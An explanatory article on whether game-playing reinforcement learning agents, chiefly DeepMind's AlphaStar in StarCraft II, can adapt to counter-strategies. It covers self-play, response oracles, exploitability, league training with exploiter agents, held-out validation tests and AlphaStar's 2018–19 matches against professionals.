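# Can game-playing AI agents adapt to new counter-strategies? Evidence from StarCraft and other games

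## What it means for a game-playing agent to adapt

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses its own moves in a game based on what it can observe. Researchers in artificial intelligence have used games to test their ideas since 1950, when Claude Shannon wrote about programming a computer to play chess. The strongest agents of the past decade learned largely by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Several reached professional level: AlphaGo in the board game Go, OpenAI Five in the team video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, from the London company DeepMind, in the war game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

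A ranking like that summarizes an agent's results against the opponents it usually meets. It doesn't show how the agent would do against a counter-strategy, a plan that beats another plan by exploiting a particular weakness, whether or not it is strong in general. People and programs trained solely for this purpose have found counter-strategies that beat some of the best agents. It is hard to determine whether agents can adapt, because researchers use the word for quite different processes and the usual measures of playing strength can fail to reveal these weaknesses at all.

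### How StarCraft works

StarCraft is a series of science-fiction war games. Blizzard Entertainment released the first in 1998, and researchers worked for years with its expansion, Brood War, before AlphaStar played the sequel. The versions differ in their units and timing, but the basic rules are the same. Two players each command one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have their own units and buildings, and a player loses when all their buildings are destroyed.

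In Brood War, as Dor explains in *The Heuristic Circle of Real-Time Strategy Process*, each player starts with one main building and four workers, which carry minerals and gas back to base. Players spend this income on fighting units, research that improves them, buildings that unlock further types of unit, and more workers. A worker bought early brings in many times its price, so growth compounds, and so do the effects of delay. Both players give orders continuously rather than in turns, and each order takes time to carry out.

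A build order is the sequence in which a player makes the first buildings and units. It commits the player to a broad plan, since money spent on a building for aircraft cannot also buy infantry. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues) goes further and treats the build order as fixing a player's long-term strategy.

An opponent's build order is hard to see. Players see only the ground near their own units (they call the rest the fog of war), so they have to send scouts to learn more, and scouts bring back only partial information. Dor gives the example of a Terran player who builds two Factories early. An experienced opponent will infer almost at once that an army of machines is coming, though the Factories might be a trap.

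Suppose one player opens greedily, spending the first minutes' income on workers and a second base, while the other trains a few cheap soldiers and sends them straight across the map. If left alone, the greedy player would be far richer later. But the soldiers arrive before the new workers have repaid their cost, when the base has few defences, and the game may end there. This attack is called a rush. It is a gamble because the attacker gave up workers to pay for soldiers, so an opponent who scouts it in time can build defences, hold, and come out with the better economy. Building those defences in every game also has a drawback, because they cost money and a cautious player will fall behind a greedy one who faces no attack.

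So rushing tends to beat greed, greed tends to beat caution, and caution tends to beat rushing. Real games don't always follow this pattern, and a much better player can win from the wrong opening. Still, choosing a plan is something of a guessing game. *Rock, Paper, StarCraft* (Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues, 2021) analysed it as one, with whole tournament programs as the options a player can pick.

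### Policies and frozen weights

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions, given the state of the game, so the agent can act differently each time it meets the same situation. In modern agents the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. AlphaStar's network had 139 million weights, 55 million of which it needed during play. It took in everything the agent had observed and done since the start of the game and produced a set of probabilities for what to do next, with which units, where, and how long to wait before looking again.

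Reinforcement learning sets the agent's weights over a very large number of games. In each game the agent receives a reward, which for AlphaStar was mainly +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A learning algorithm compares the results with its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly, so that actions followed by better results than predicted become more probable and actions followed by worse results become less probable.

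Designers normally stop this process before they test or release an agent, leaving a frozen policy whose weights no longer change. They do this partly for practical reasons. A game of StarCraft II takes thousands of actions and yields one result at the end, so one defeat, or even a handful, gives little information about which actions caused the loss. A frozen policy also stays the same as the one its designers tested.

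### Within a game, between games, and by retraining

An agent with frozen weights can still react to its opponent during a game if it has memory. AlphaStar's network included an LSTM, a component that stores a set of numbers and updates them at each step. If a scout sees enemy aircraft and then dies, the aircraft disappear from view, but the sighting has already changed the stored numbers, which affect the probabilities of the agent's later actions. The agent may then build anti-aircraft defences that it would otherwise have skipped. Some designs also include opponent modelling, an explicit prediction of the opponent's hidden strategy based on what the agent has seen.

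However, all of these reactions were fixed during training. In game theory, the entire policy, with every branch of the form "after seeing this, do that", counts as one strategy. The policy can take a branch that no opponent has triggered before, but it cannot add a new one. When a manoeuvre is out of distribution, that is, unlike the situations and opponents the agent met in training, the network still produces an action, but training did not test whether that action was good. It will sometimes be good, since networks do generalise, but experiments are needed to find out how often.

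To adapt between games, an agent must carry something over from one game to the next, such as a record of results, notes on a named opponent, or a changed preference among openings. A simple adaptive program stores several complete strategies, counts how often each has beaten the current opponent, and mostly plays the one with the best record. A frozen policy whose memory starts empty each game enters its hundredth game against the same person exactly as it entered the first. If a counter-strategy beat it once for a systematic reason, that strategy will keep working, apart from chance variation.

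Retraining replaces the agent's weights. Developers notice a weakness, add opponents that exploit it to the training games, run the learning algorithm again, and release a new policy. This can take weeks of computing, and it may introduce a new weakness while fixing the old one. It is also debatable whether the agent or its developers adapted, since the agent that lost is replaced, and the people who run the training notice the weakness and make many of the choices about how to fix it.

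Ontañón and colleagues distinguished in nearly the same way between Brood War programs' learning before play, during a game, and from one game to the next. They judged that hard-coded strategies made adaptive behaviour difficult to achieve and were easy for adaptive opponents to exploit, and they described learning between games as unsolved in general. These distinctions matter when reading results, because if an agent loses one day and wins the next, it may have changed its opening, its developers may have changed its weights, or its opponent may have played worse.

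### Cycles and how training deals with them

In some games strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In non-transitive games, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example, and rushing, caution and greed form the same kind of cycle.

Non-transitivity is a problem for self-play, which trains an agent against copies of itself. In a transitive game, an agent that beats its previous version has improved. In rock-paper-scissors, however, an agent that favours rock plays a copy that also favours rock, so it learns to favour paper. Its copies then favour paper too, so it learns to favour scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the agent ends up where it began. A StarCraft agent could cycle in the same way, forgetting how to stop a rush once its copies no longer rush.

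In fictitious self-play, the learner trains against an even mixture of all its past policies instead of the latest one. If it starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors, the best response is paper. Paper is also the best response to a history of one rock and one paper, and only after that second paper is scissors an equally good response. The runs of each choice keep getting longer, so the newest policy never settles, but the average over the whole history approaches one third each. When both players use that average strategy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The average also converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games generally (games in which one side's gain is the other's loss).

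Vinyals and colleagues compared the two procedures in StarCraft II, in a reduced setting with one map and only Protoss players. They recorded a learner's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training. Plain self-play scored 46% and fictitious self-play 69%. But plain self-play did better on Elo, the rating system borrowed from chess, reaching 1,519 against a set of test agents while fictitious self-play reached only 1,143. Fictitious self-play helps the learner keep beating its old versions, but one drawback is that it spends many games on versions that no longer offer any challenge.

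Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combine these procedures and others into a single scheme called policy-space response oracles. It begins with one policy for each player, which acts at random. The average scores from games among all the policies collected so far go into a table. A solver uses the table to compute a mixture for each player, which specifies how often to use each policy. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture. The aim is a best response, the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent or mixture of opponents. The new policy joins the pool, its average scores are added to the table after more games, and the procedure repeats.

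The older methods differ in the mixture they use. Putting all the weight on the most recent frozen policy gives iterated best response, which cycles. Weighting every past policy equally gives fictitious play, and using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starting from rock first adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is to play only paper, so it adds scissors next. The equilibrium is then to play each one third of the time, and no new response gains anything.

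It did so by listing every strategy in the game, though, which Lanctot and colleagues note is the worst case for the method. StarCraft has far too many strategies to list. They also warn that responses to an equilibrium may not generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches, and an eccentric opponent may well go there. Their remedy was to give every policy in the pool at least a small probability of being used.

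One of their experiments shows how narrow the learning can be without such variety. Two agents learned to play laser tag on a small grid, each treating the other as part of the environment. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and then paired agents from separate runs. Although these agents had learned with the same algorithm on the same map, their combined reward was 34% lower on the smallest map and 72% lower on the largest than that of agents that had trained together. A parallel version of response oracles cut those losses to 5.5% and 15%. In two other grid games, where the agents had little need to coordinate, pairing agents from separate runs caused hardly any loss even without this method.

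AlphaStar's league training, which adds learners trained to find weaknesses in the others, is a method of the same kind. Researchers are still extending the general method. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents one recent variant, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate the policies.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) uses the shape of a spinning top to explain how large a pool of strategies learning a game requires. Height stands for general strength, and width at each height stands for the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The tip at the bottom holds the few strategies that lose to everything, the wide middle holds a huge variety of mediocre ones, and the top narrows because the strongest strategies differ less in style. To test this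 picture, the researchers tabulated results among roughly 1,000 sampled programs per game for small board games such as Connect Four and 3×3 Go. They then simulated learning with pools of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with one that beat the pool on average. Small pools went round in cycles, but almost all pools above a critical size reached the best strategies. The table for StarCraft II came from about 900 players in AlphaStar's league, and the researchers caution that its shape reflects how that league came about and not necessarily the game itself.

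This picture does not show that strong agents are largely safe from counter-strategies. The sampled board-game programs were tree searches of varying depth, and none had been trained to exploit a weakness in a particular neural network. Trained adversaries have since beaten superhuman Go programs. Czarnecki and colleagues also suspected that cycles cause more difficulty for learning algorithms than for people, because an algorithm trained only to beat a given pool of opponents may produce a strategy that does so but is otherwise weak.

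### Exploitability and the worst case

A cleaner way to state how vulnerable an agent is begins with its best response. Write v(π, σ) for the average score of policy π against an opponent σ, b(π) for the best response to π, and v* for the score that perfect play guarantees. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure the shortfall of a policy as

v* − v(π, b(π)),

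and average it over the two sides of the game to get exploitability. In words, it is how much a best response gains against a policy, compared with what it would gain against perfect play.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player loses half the games, draws a quarter and wins a quarter, for an average of −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. An opponent who always played rock would only break even, and one who always played scissors would lose 0.25 a game, so paper is the best response. Perfect play guarantees an average of 0, and the player falls 0.25 short of that against the best response, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Exploitability is 1 for someone who always plays rock and 0 for someone who mixes the three equally.

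The equal mixer is safe without adapting, because no opponent can do better than break even against it on average. But it also wins nothing from the rock-lover. To win, it would have to play paper more often, which an opponent could exploit by playing scissors. The same tension appears in larger games. Tavares and colleagues found that when StarCraft programs choose among strategies, departing from equilibrium gives better results against opponents who choose badly. In Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards, Lanctot and colleagues found that response oracles won more against a set of fixed opponents than a neural form of fictitious self-play did, but were more exploitable. They presume the response-oracle policies won more because they had learned to recognise an opponent's flaws and adjust during the game. So an agent may be hard to exploit without being good at adapting, or the reverse.

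Exploitability also has drawbacks. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line scores as badly as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also considering how much training it takes to find the win. Nobody can compute exploitability in large games, because doing so requires going through the whole tree of possible play. This is barely feasible for a simple form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go with about 10¹⁷⁰. For StarCraft, Ontañón and colleagues estimated about 10¹⁶⁸⁵ arrangements from the positions of 400 units alone.

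Researchers can train an opponent against an agent. If the agent's policy is frozen, it behaves like a fixed part of the environment, and finding the best response becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem. This is the basic reason frozen policies are vulnerable. An attacker can practise against one for as long as time and computing budget allow, and whatever works at the end of practice will work in the match. If the agent changed between games, the attacker could not rely on this.

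Ordinary match results can hide such exposure. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train an agent at Leduc poker. The agent lost about 0.7 points a game to a near-equilibrium player, but a best response to it would have won about 2.4 points a game, slightly more than a best response to a random player would win.

An average over many opponents can hide even more. Imagine an agent that faces 100 opponents equally often, wins every game against 99 of them and loses every game to the last. Its average win rate is 99%, but its worst-case win rate, the lowest against any opponent in the set, is 0%. The average is a fair guide to its results on a public ladder, where opponents come and go, but the worst-case rate is a better guide to its results against one person who has worked out what the hundredth opponent does. AlphaStar was tested on a public ladder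 under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues state that the test did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play.

Training an agent to maximise its average win rate can preserve a weakness. If the agent always loses to one of 100 opponents, learning to beat that opponent every time would raise the average by one percentage point. But if this also lowered its win rate against each of the other 99 by slightly more than one point, the average would fall, so training to maximise the average would leave the weakness in place.

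Reporting the worst case as well as the average is therefore an improvement, and some researchers do. Mathieu and colleagues, for instance, base a robustness score for StarCraft II agents on the lowest win rate over a small fixed set of reference agents. But apart from noise due to the limited number of games, a worst case measured over a finite set of opponents can be higher than the true one but never lower, because the set may leave out the opponent that beats the agent most often. Removing the hundredth opponent from the example raises the measured worst case from 0% to 100%, though the agent is the same.

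A trained opponent is a better test than a fixed list of opponents because it searches for strategies the list omits, but it can also make an agent look less exploitable than it is. Timbers and colleagues tested their learned best response against deliberately foolish strategies in a simplified no-limit poker game, where they could calculate the exact answer. Against a player who always calls, it found 69% of the available gain, while an older method built on poker-specific rules found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the learned response found 99% and the older method 65%. Either method alone would have made one of the two players look about a third less exploitable than it was. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can fail simply because the attacker searched badly.

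## How AlphaStar was trained against counter-strategies

DeepMind made the search for weaknesses part of AlphaStar's training. In the version that reached Grandmaster level, twelve agents trained side by side for 44 days, and nine of them were trained only to find strategies that beat the others. The other three, one for each race, were trained to beat every opponent and later played against people. All twelve started as copies of networks trained to imitate human games. Without that start, they would have learned very little about playing StarCraft II, but it also influenced which counter-strategies they were likely to find.

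### Imitating human players

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 replays (recordings of past games) by people in the top 22% of players. At each step of a replay, the network received what the player could see and assigned a probability to every possible action. The learning algorithm then adjusted the network's weights to make the player's actual choice more probable. They trained a separate network for each race. They then continued training on 16,000 winning games at ratings above 6,200, roughly the top 0.1% of players. This raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" program from 87% to 96% when both sides played the Protoss race.

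Trained only by imitation, the networks played better than 84% of ranked players. The designers cared more about variety than strength at this stage, and they report that the networks could build every unit in the game and played differently from one game to the next.

Variety mattered because trial and error rarely discovers a whole new strategy in StarCraft. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and it learns whether it has won only after thousands of steps. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. To switch to aircraft, it would have to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and control them well. An agent that does only part of this, or does it badly, loses more often than before, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units. According to *AlphaStar* (2019), the October post in which DeepMind announced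 the results, an agent has almost no chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge. The difficulty also affects defence, because an agent gets no practice against an air force if none of its opponents can build one.

### Keeping human strategies in play

An agent that starts with many strategies can still lose them, because reinforcement learning concentrates on the ones that are easier to improve. DeepMind explains that the others then fall behind and look worse than they are, so the agent abandons them. AlphaStar's designers used two methods to prevent this.

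The strategy statistic z summarizes how one person played one game. It lists the first 20 buildings and units in the order the person made them and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared over the whole game. While AlphaStar's network was learning to imitate human games, it usually received the z of the game it was copying, but in 10% of cases it received zeros instead. This taught it both to follow a given plan and to play without one.

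During reinforcement learning, the training system drew a z at random from the human data and gave the main agents extra reward for following it. For the build order, the reward depended on the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. If z begins with a Pylon and two Gateways, and the agent builds a Pylon, a Gateway and a Forge, the distance is 1 because one replacement makes the sequences match. For the rest of z, the reward depended on how many entries differed. Each of these rewards was active only a quarter of the time, so winning remained the main goal.

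The statistic z describes only the agent's own plan, so it is not a form of opponent modelling. It made the main agents practise many openings, so they also faced many openings when they played one another. In principle, DeepMind could have used z to adapt between games, by choosing a different value after each loss to the same person. DeepMind didn't try this on the public ladder, where the agents played without z and chose their own openings.

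The other method was a penalty for departing from human play. At every step, the training algorithm compared the agent's action probabilities with those of the imitation network and penalized the agent according to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The agent could still learn unusual actions, but only if they improved its results by enough to outweigh the penalty, and a plan made up of hundreds of unusual actions was penalized repeatedly.

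Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, objects to this use of human data, which he says enters the system in three ways. The agent first learns by imitating human games. It is then rewarded for following z, which encourages it to copy a human player when it might have explored new tactics, and penalized for moving far from the policy it learned by imitation. Liu contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that beat the original AlphaGo without training on any human games. His study is based on a small-scale reproduction of AlphaStar and 90 AlphaStar replays.

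AlphaStar's designers had evidence that StarCraft II is different. In experiments called ablations, they retrained the system with parts left out. Each run used a single map, only Protoss against Protoss, and lasted 10¹⁰ steps, roughly a twentieth of the full training. The runs included exploiters only when the experiment required them. The researchers rated each result on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" opponent scores 418 and its "elite" opponent scores 603.

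| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the very easy opponent. Starting from imitation improved it greatly, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points without the penalty. Introducing the penalty added another 380. The penalty, which Liu regards as a restraint on exploration, was therefore also one of the main sources of AlphaStar's strength.

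That doesn't refute his objection, because the agents that served as opponents in this test had learned from human games. The ratings therefore measure how well each version played against roughly human strategies. An agent could gain 380 points on that scale and be no better prepared for a strategy that people never use. The runs were also short, so they don't show what an agent without human data might achieve with far more training.

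### Main agents and exploiters

The league was a growing pool of players, made up of twelve learning agents and frozen copies of them saved at intervals. By the end it held almost 900 distinct players. In ordinary self-play, every agent tries to win as often as possible. DeepMind compares its alternative to practising with friends. A good practice partner helps most by using whatever strategy exposes the other player's flaws, and doesn't need to beat everyone. DeepMind therefore gave the learning agents three different roles.

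| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past players that cause particular trouble | Current main agents, or their past versions while the exploiter is still too weak | All past players |
| **Frozen copy joins the league** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
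| **Reset to the imitation network** | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with probability 25% |

A main agent was the product of the whole training process and was never reset. It played 15% of its games against old main agents that it had forgotten how to beat and against past main exploiters. When there were none of these, it used those games for self-play.

A main exploiter looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. After each reset it played like the imitation network, so it would have lost almost every game against a main agent near Grandmaster level and learned very little. For half of its games, and whenever its chance of winning against the current main agents was below 20%, it therefore practised against earlier, weaker versions of them. Once it had found a strategy that worked, or had run out of time, the system froze a copy and reset the exploiter. The main agents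 then played the frozen copy among their past opponents and learned to beat it, while the exploiter began a new search.

These resets encouraged variety, because an exploiter that kept its weights might have gone on refining the same attack. They also limited how long each search could last. In *TStarBot-X*, which describes a smaller reconstruction of AlphaStar at the Chinese company Tencent, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculate from the published figures that a main exploiter was reset about once a day and a league exploiter about every two days on average.

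League exploiters look for weaknesses that all the players share. Their strategies don't have to be sound, because no agent in the league trains specifically to beat them. Consistent with this, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beat the next at least 70% of the time, that included at least one exploiter. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. The larger number of exploiters explains only part of this gap. If main agents made up a quarter of the players, as they did of the learners, an even spread of cycles would have included more than 40,000 made up only of main agents. In general, newer main agents beat older ones, while exploiters beat some opponents and lost badly to others.

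DeepMind tried a looser arrangement before it settled on these fixed roles. An earlier post, also called DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) and published that January, describes a 14-day league of Protoss players in which each agent had its own changing objective. One agent might have to beat a single rival, and another a range of opponents while building more of a particular unit. Risky early attacks were popular at first, including rushes with Photon Cannons (armed buildings placed near the enemy base) and Dark Templars (invisible soldiers), but the agents stopped using them as training went on. For each match, DeepMind drew several agents from the league's Nash equilibrium, so a human opponent faced a different one in each game, whereas the October version had a single network for each race.

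*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that exploiters add significantly to the computation. Some methods developed after AlphaStar, such as *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), are designed to train exploiters with less data.

### Choosing which past players to face

With hundreds of frozen players in the league, the training system needed a rule for choosing among them. To avoid the games that fictitious self-play wastes on easy opponents, AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play, which depends on the agent's estimated win rate x against each candidate. The probability of meeting opponent B is

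f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all candidates C and f is a weighting function. The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the opponents that the agent finds hardest. A larger p concentrates the games on them more strongly. Vinyals and colleagues leave the value of p open, and DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, part of an open-source reconstruction of the league, sets it to 2.

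If an agent beats its three possible opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights with p = 2 are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.90, gives the share of games the agent plays against that opponent.

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal choice | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
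| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows the alternative weighting f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents about as strong as the agent and gives weights of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16. An agent that loses every game to a much stronger opponent learns little from the results, so main exploiters used this weighting when they practised against older main agents, and struggling main agents used it too.

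An agent that only maximises its average win rate can safely ignore a strategy used by one opponent in a hundred. Favouring hard opponents partly solves this problem. Suppose a main agent beats 99 past players in 95% of games and beats one newly frozen exploiter in 20%. The exploiter would get 1% of the games if all opponents were equally likely to be chosen, but the squared weighting gives it 72%. As the main agent learns to beat the exploiter, that share falls to 50% when it wins half their games and 14% when it wins four in five. The system kept re-estimating the win rates, so the exploiter's share would rise again if the agent later forgot its defence.

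Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst case, though that worst case covers only the players in the league. The formula can raise the share of a rare counter-strategy from 1% to 72%, but it gives no weight to a strategy that no player in the league uses.

### What the league added

In the same reduced set-up, the researchers compared ways of choosing opponents. Prioritised fictitious self-play alone reached an Elo of 1,273, better than ordinary fictitious self-play but well below plain self-play. Splitting the games equally between self-play and the prioritised method gave 1,540, slightly above plain self-play. The agent trained on the mixture also forgot much less. Its lowest win rate against its own past versions was 71%, compared with 46% for plain self-play. These win rates measure memory, because the past versions used no strategy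 that was new to the agent.

Adding exploiters improved the main agents further.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Under the rating model the researchers used, the total gain of 284 Elo points corresponds to winning between about two-thirds and three-quarters of games.

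Relative population performance compares whole leagues. The researchers tabulate the win rate of every player in league A against every player in league B. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of that table, which gives each league a mixture of its own players. The score is A's expected result when both leagues use those mixtures. If A has only a rock player, and B has a rock player and a paper player, then B's mixture is all paper and A scores 0%, even though A's player is as good as B's rock player.

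The example also shows why the rise from 6% to 62% can't be attributed entirely to better main agents. A league with exploiters has more specialists to choose from, so it would score better even if its main agents hadn't improved. People who played AlphaStar on the ladder faced a main agent alone. The Elo column better measures how much the main agents improved. Its test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, so the gain in Elo means that the agents trained with exploiters were better at handling the kinds of strategies exploiters find.

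During training, a separate part of AlphaStar that could see both sides of the game predicted who would win. If a hidden army was about to arrive, the predicted chance of winning could already be low, which helped the algorithm work out which earlier decisions had been mistakes. In an ablation, agents trained against a fixed mixture of ten league exploiters won 82% of games when the predictions used the opponent's information and 22% when they didn't. The policy, which chose the agent's actions, never had this information, so in a real game it still had to rely on what its scouts had found.

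DeepMind limited how often AlphaStar could act, to make its games against people fairer. Removing the limit made the agent weaker, lowering its Elo from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have mostly learned fine control of units in battle, and so learned a narrower range of strategies.

### The test on 17 held-out strategies

To test directly whether the league prepared AlphaStar for opponents it had not met, which none of these experiments did, the researchers built 17 validation agents and kept them out of the league. Each followed a fixed z from a list hand-picked for its interesting strategies, including a cannon rush and an early switch to flying units. At intervals during the 44 days, the main agents played 160 games against each validation agent.

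The main agents beat a growing share of the 17 validation agents as training went on. The caption to the published graph mistakenly describes the share of validation agents that beat the main agents, and *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the system's lead developers, repeats this wording. The graph's axis and the article's main text both make clear that the main agents were the ones winning more.

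Vinyals and colleagues conclude that league training is robust to "unseen strategies". The main agents had not faced the validation agents before, but the validation agents' strategies came from human play, as did the main agents' starting weights and the z that guided their training. The cannon rush had also already appeared in this kind of training, since agents in DeepMind's January league came to favour it without being directed to. The validation agents also came from the same pipeline as the agents they tested, with the same imitation stage and their own league, which had main agents but no exploiters. They would therefore have shared many habits of movement and timing with AlphaStar that a human opponent, or a program built differently, would not.

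The threshold for success was also fairly low. A main agent counted as beating a strategy if it won more than 80 of the 160 games, so an agent that lost 79 games to a cannon rush would pass. But an opponent who could win almost half the time with one simple plan would have good reason to keep using it.

Each validation agent had learned to carry out its assigned strategy well, and it did so without looking for weaknesses in the agent it was playing. The test shows that the main agents became better at handling recognised human strategies played by unfamiliar opponents. This is a form of generalisation, and more than many game-playing agents of the time could show. The test gives little indication of how the main agents would do against an opponent who had studied the finished agent. The main exploiters did attack the main agents directly, but their falling success late in training is harder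 to interpret. It could mean either that the main agents had few weaknesses left or that the exploiters had become worse at finding them.

### Strategies that the training never reached

AlphaStar had to use a single policy for each race. A main agent knew its opponent's race but not which member of the league it was facing, so it could cope with a rush either by scouting, recognising the attack and responding, or by opening cautiously in every game. Training rewarded a win by either method, so a high win rate against many kinds of attack doesn't prove that AlphaStar had learned to react within a game. *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, a later analysis of the system's code and replays, lists scouting among the things AlphaStar lacked.

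A counter-strategy could enter the league from the replays, or an exploiter could find it. The replays covered many strategies, but they all showed people playing other people for rating points. They probably contained few tricks that work only against a program because any human would see through them at once.

An exploiter could find such a trick, and some probably did. But every exploiter started from human play, was penalized for moving away from it, and was likely to be reset after a day or two. These conditions made it easy to find attacks close to ordinary play but hard to find one that began with a long series of odd moves, because the exploiter would lose games and be penalized at each step before it saw any benefit. The same obstacle stops an agent with ground units from learning to use aircraft, and imitating humans removes it only for strategies that people already play.

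The search could fail badly, as Han and colleagues found when they used AlphaStar's training method with far less computing power. Their system consumed data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate and generated it at 1/73. They trained one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg. The agents kept getting stronger, but in several repetitions the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league built only a narrow range of units. The researchers attributed this to insufficient exploration and concluded that prioritised fictitious self-play does not by itself lead an agent to robust or novel policies.

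One problem was that an exploiter must play well before it can exploit anything. Training the exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, they were too weak to threaten the main agent, which never reset and drew further ahead. No exploiter was good enough to exploit any weaknesses the main agent had at that point.

Han and colleagues gave the exploiters better starting points. They sorted human replays into six overlapping groups, each built around a particular unit or strategy, such as attacking with workers or using tunnels to move an army across the map. They trained a separate imitation network on each group and started some exploiters from these networks. The league then produced a much wider range of units and strategies. However, this variety came from adding more human knowledge, so the change widened the search among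 strategies people already use but did little to help find others.

AlphaStar's own exploiters may have been less limited than these. They had vastly more computing power and three races to work with. Han and colleagues also note that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept improving throughout training despite frequent resets, which implies that they could climb from the imitation network to a competitive level within a single attempt. The failure of the small-scale exploiters shows that the method depends heavily on how well exploiters search, but it doesn't show how much AlphaStar's exploiters missed.

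A strategy that never came up in training may still fail against the agent, because the network may generalise to it or the strategy may be bad. Liu argues that novel tactics can still beat AlphaStar easily. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft researcher and a reviewer of the *Nature* article, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program to date, but Garisto (2019) reports that he also thought it vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. Someone looking for such a strategy could practise against a frozen policy, whereas a main exploiter had about a day to beat a main agent that was still learning.

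## AlphaStar's games against people

In December 2018 and January 2019, two professionals who knew they were facing a program played eleven games against early versions of AlphaStar. In the summer of 2019, players on Battle.net, the public server for StarCraft II, met later versions that used anonymous accounts. The agents' weights did not change during testing, so an agent could adapt only within a game.

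### Ten wins against professionals

The early version of AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. Its first opponent, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, was a professional who normally played Zerg. He prepared by playing about a hundred games as Protoss and, according to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), rated his own Protoss play below professional standard. AlphaStar beat him 5–0 on 12 December 2018. A week later, after more training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. MaNa specialized in Protoss, and DeepMind considered him one of the ten strongest Protoss players.

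Each player faced a different agent in every game. One agent might favour Stalkers, mobile soldiers that can also shoot at aircraft, while another built large numbers of Disruptors, which fire slow but devastating balls of energy. A player who worked out how to counter one agent's plan therefore never got to use that counter against it. No agent had any information about the earlier games, though to the player AlphaStar could look like a single opponent that changed its strategy after each one. The variety protected AlphaStar from counter-strategies, just as choosing rock, paper and scissors at random and equally often protects a player of that game.

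The human players were also at a disadvantage because AlphaStar was unfamiliar to them. In a message reproduced by Fortune (2019), TLO wrote that it is very difficult to play an opponent so unlike a human without previous experience of it. MaNa said he had realised how much his game relies on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Both had learned the game by playing people, and each had only five games to adjust to AlphaStar.

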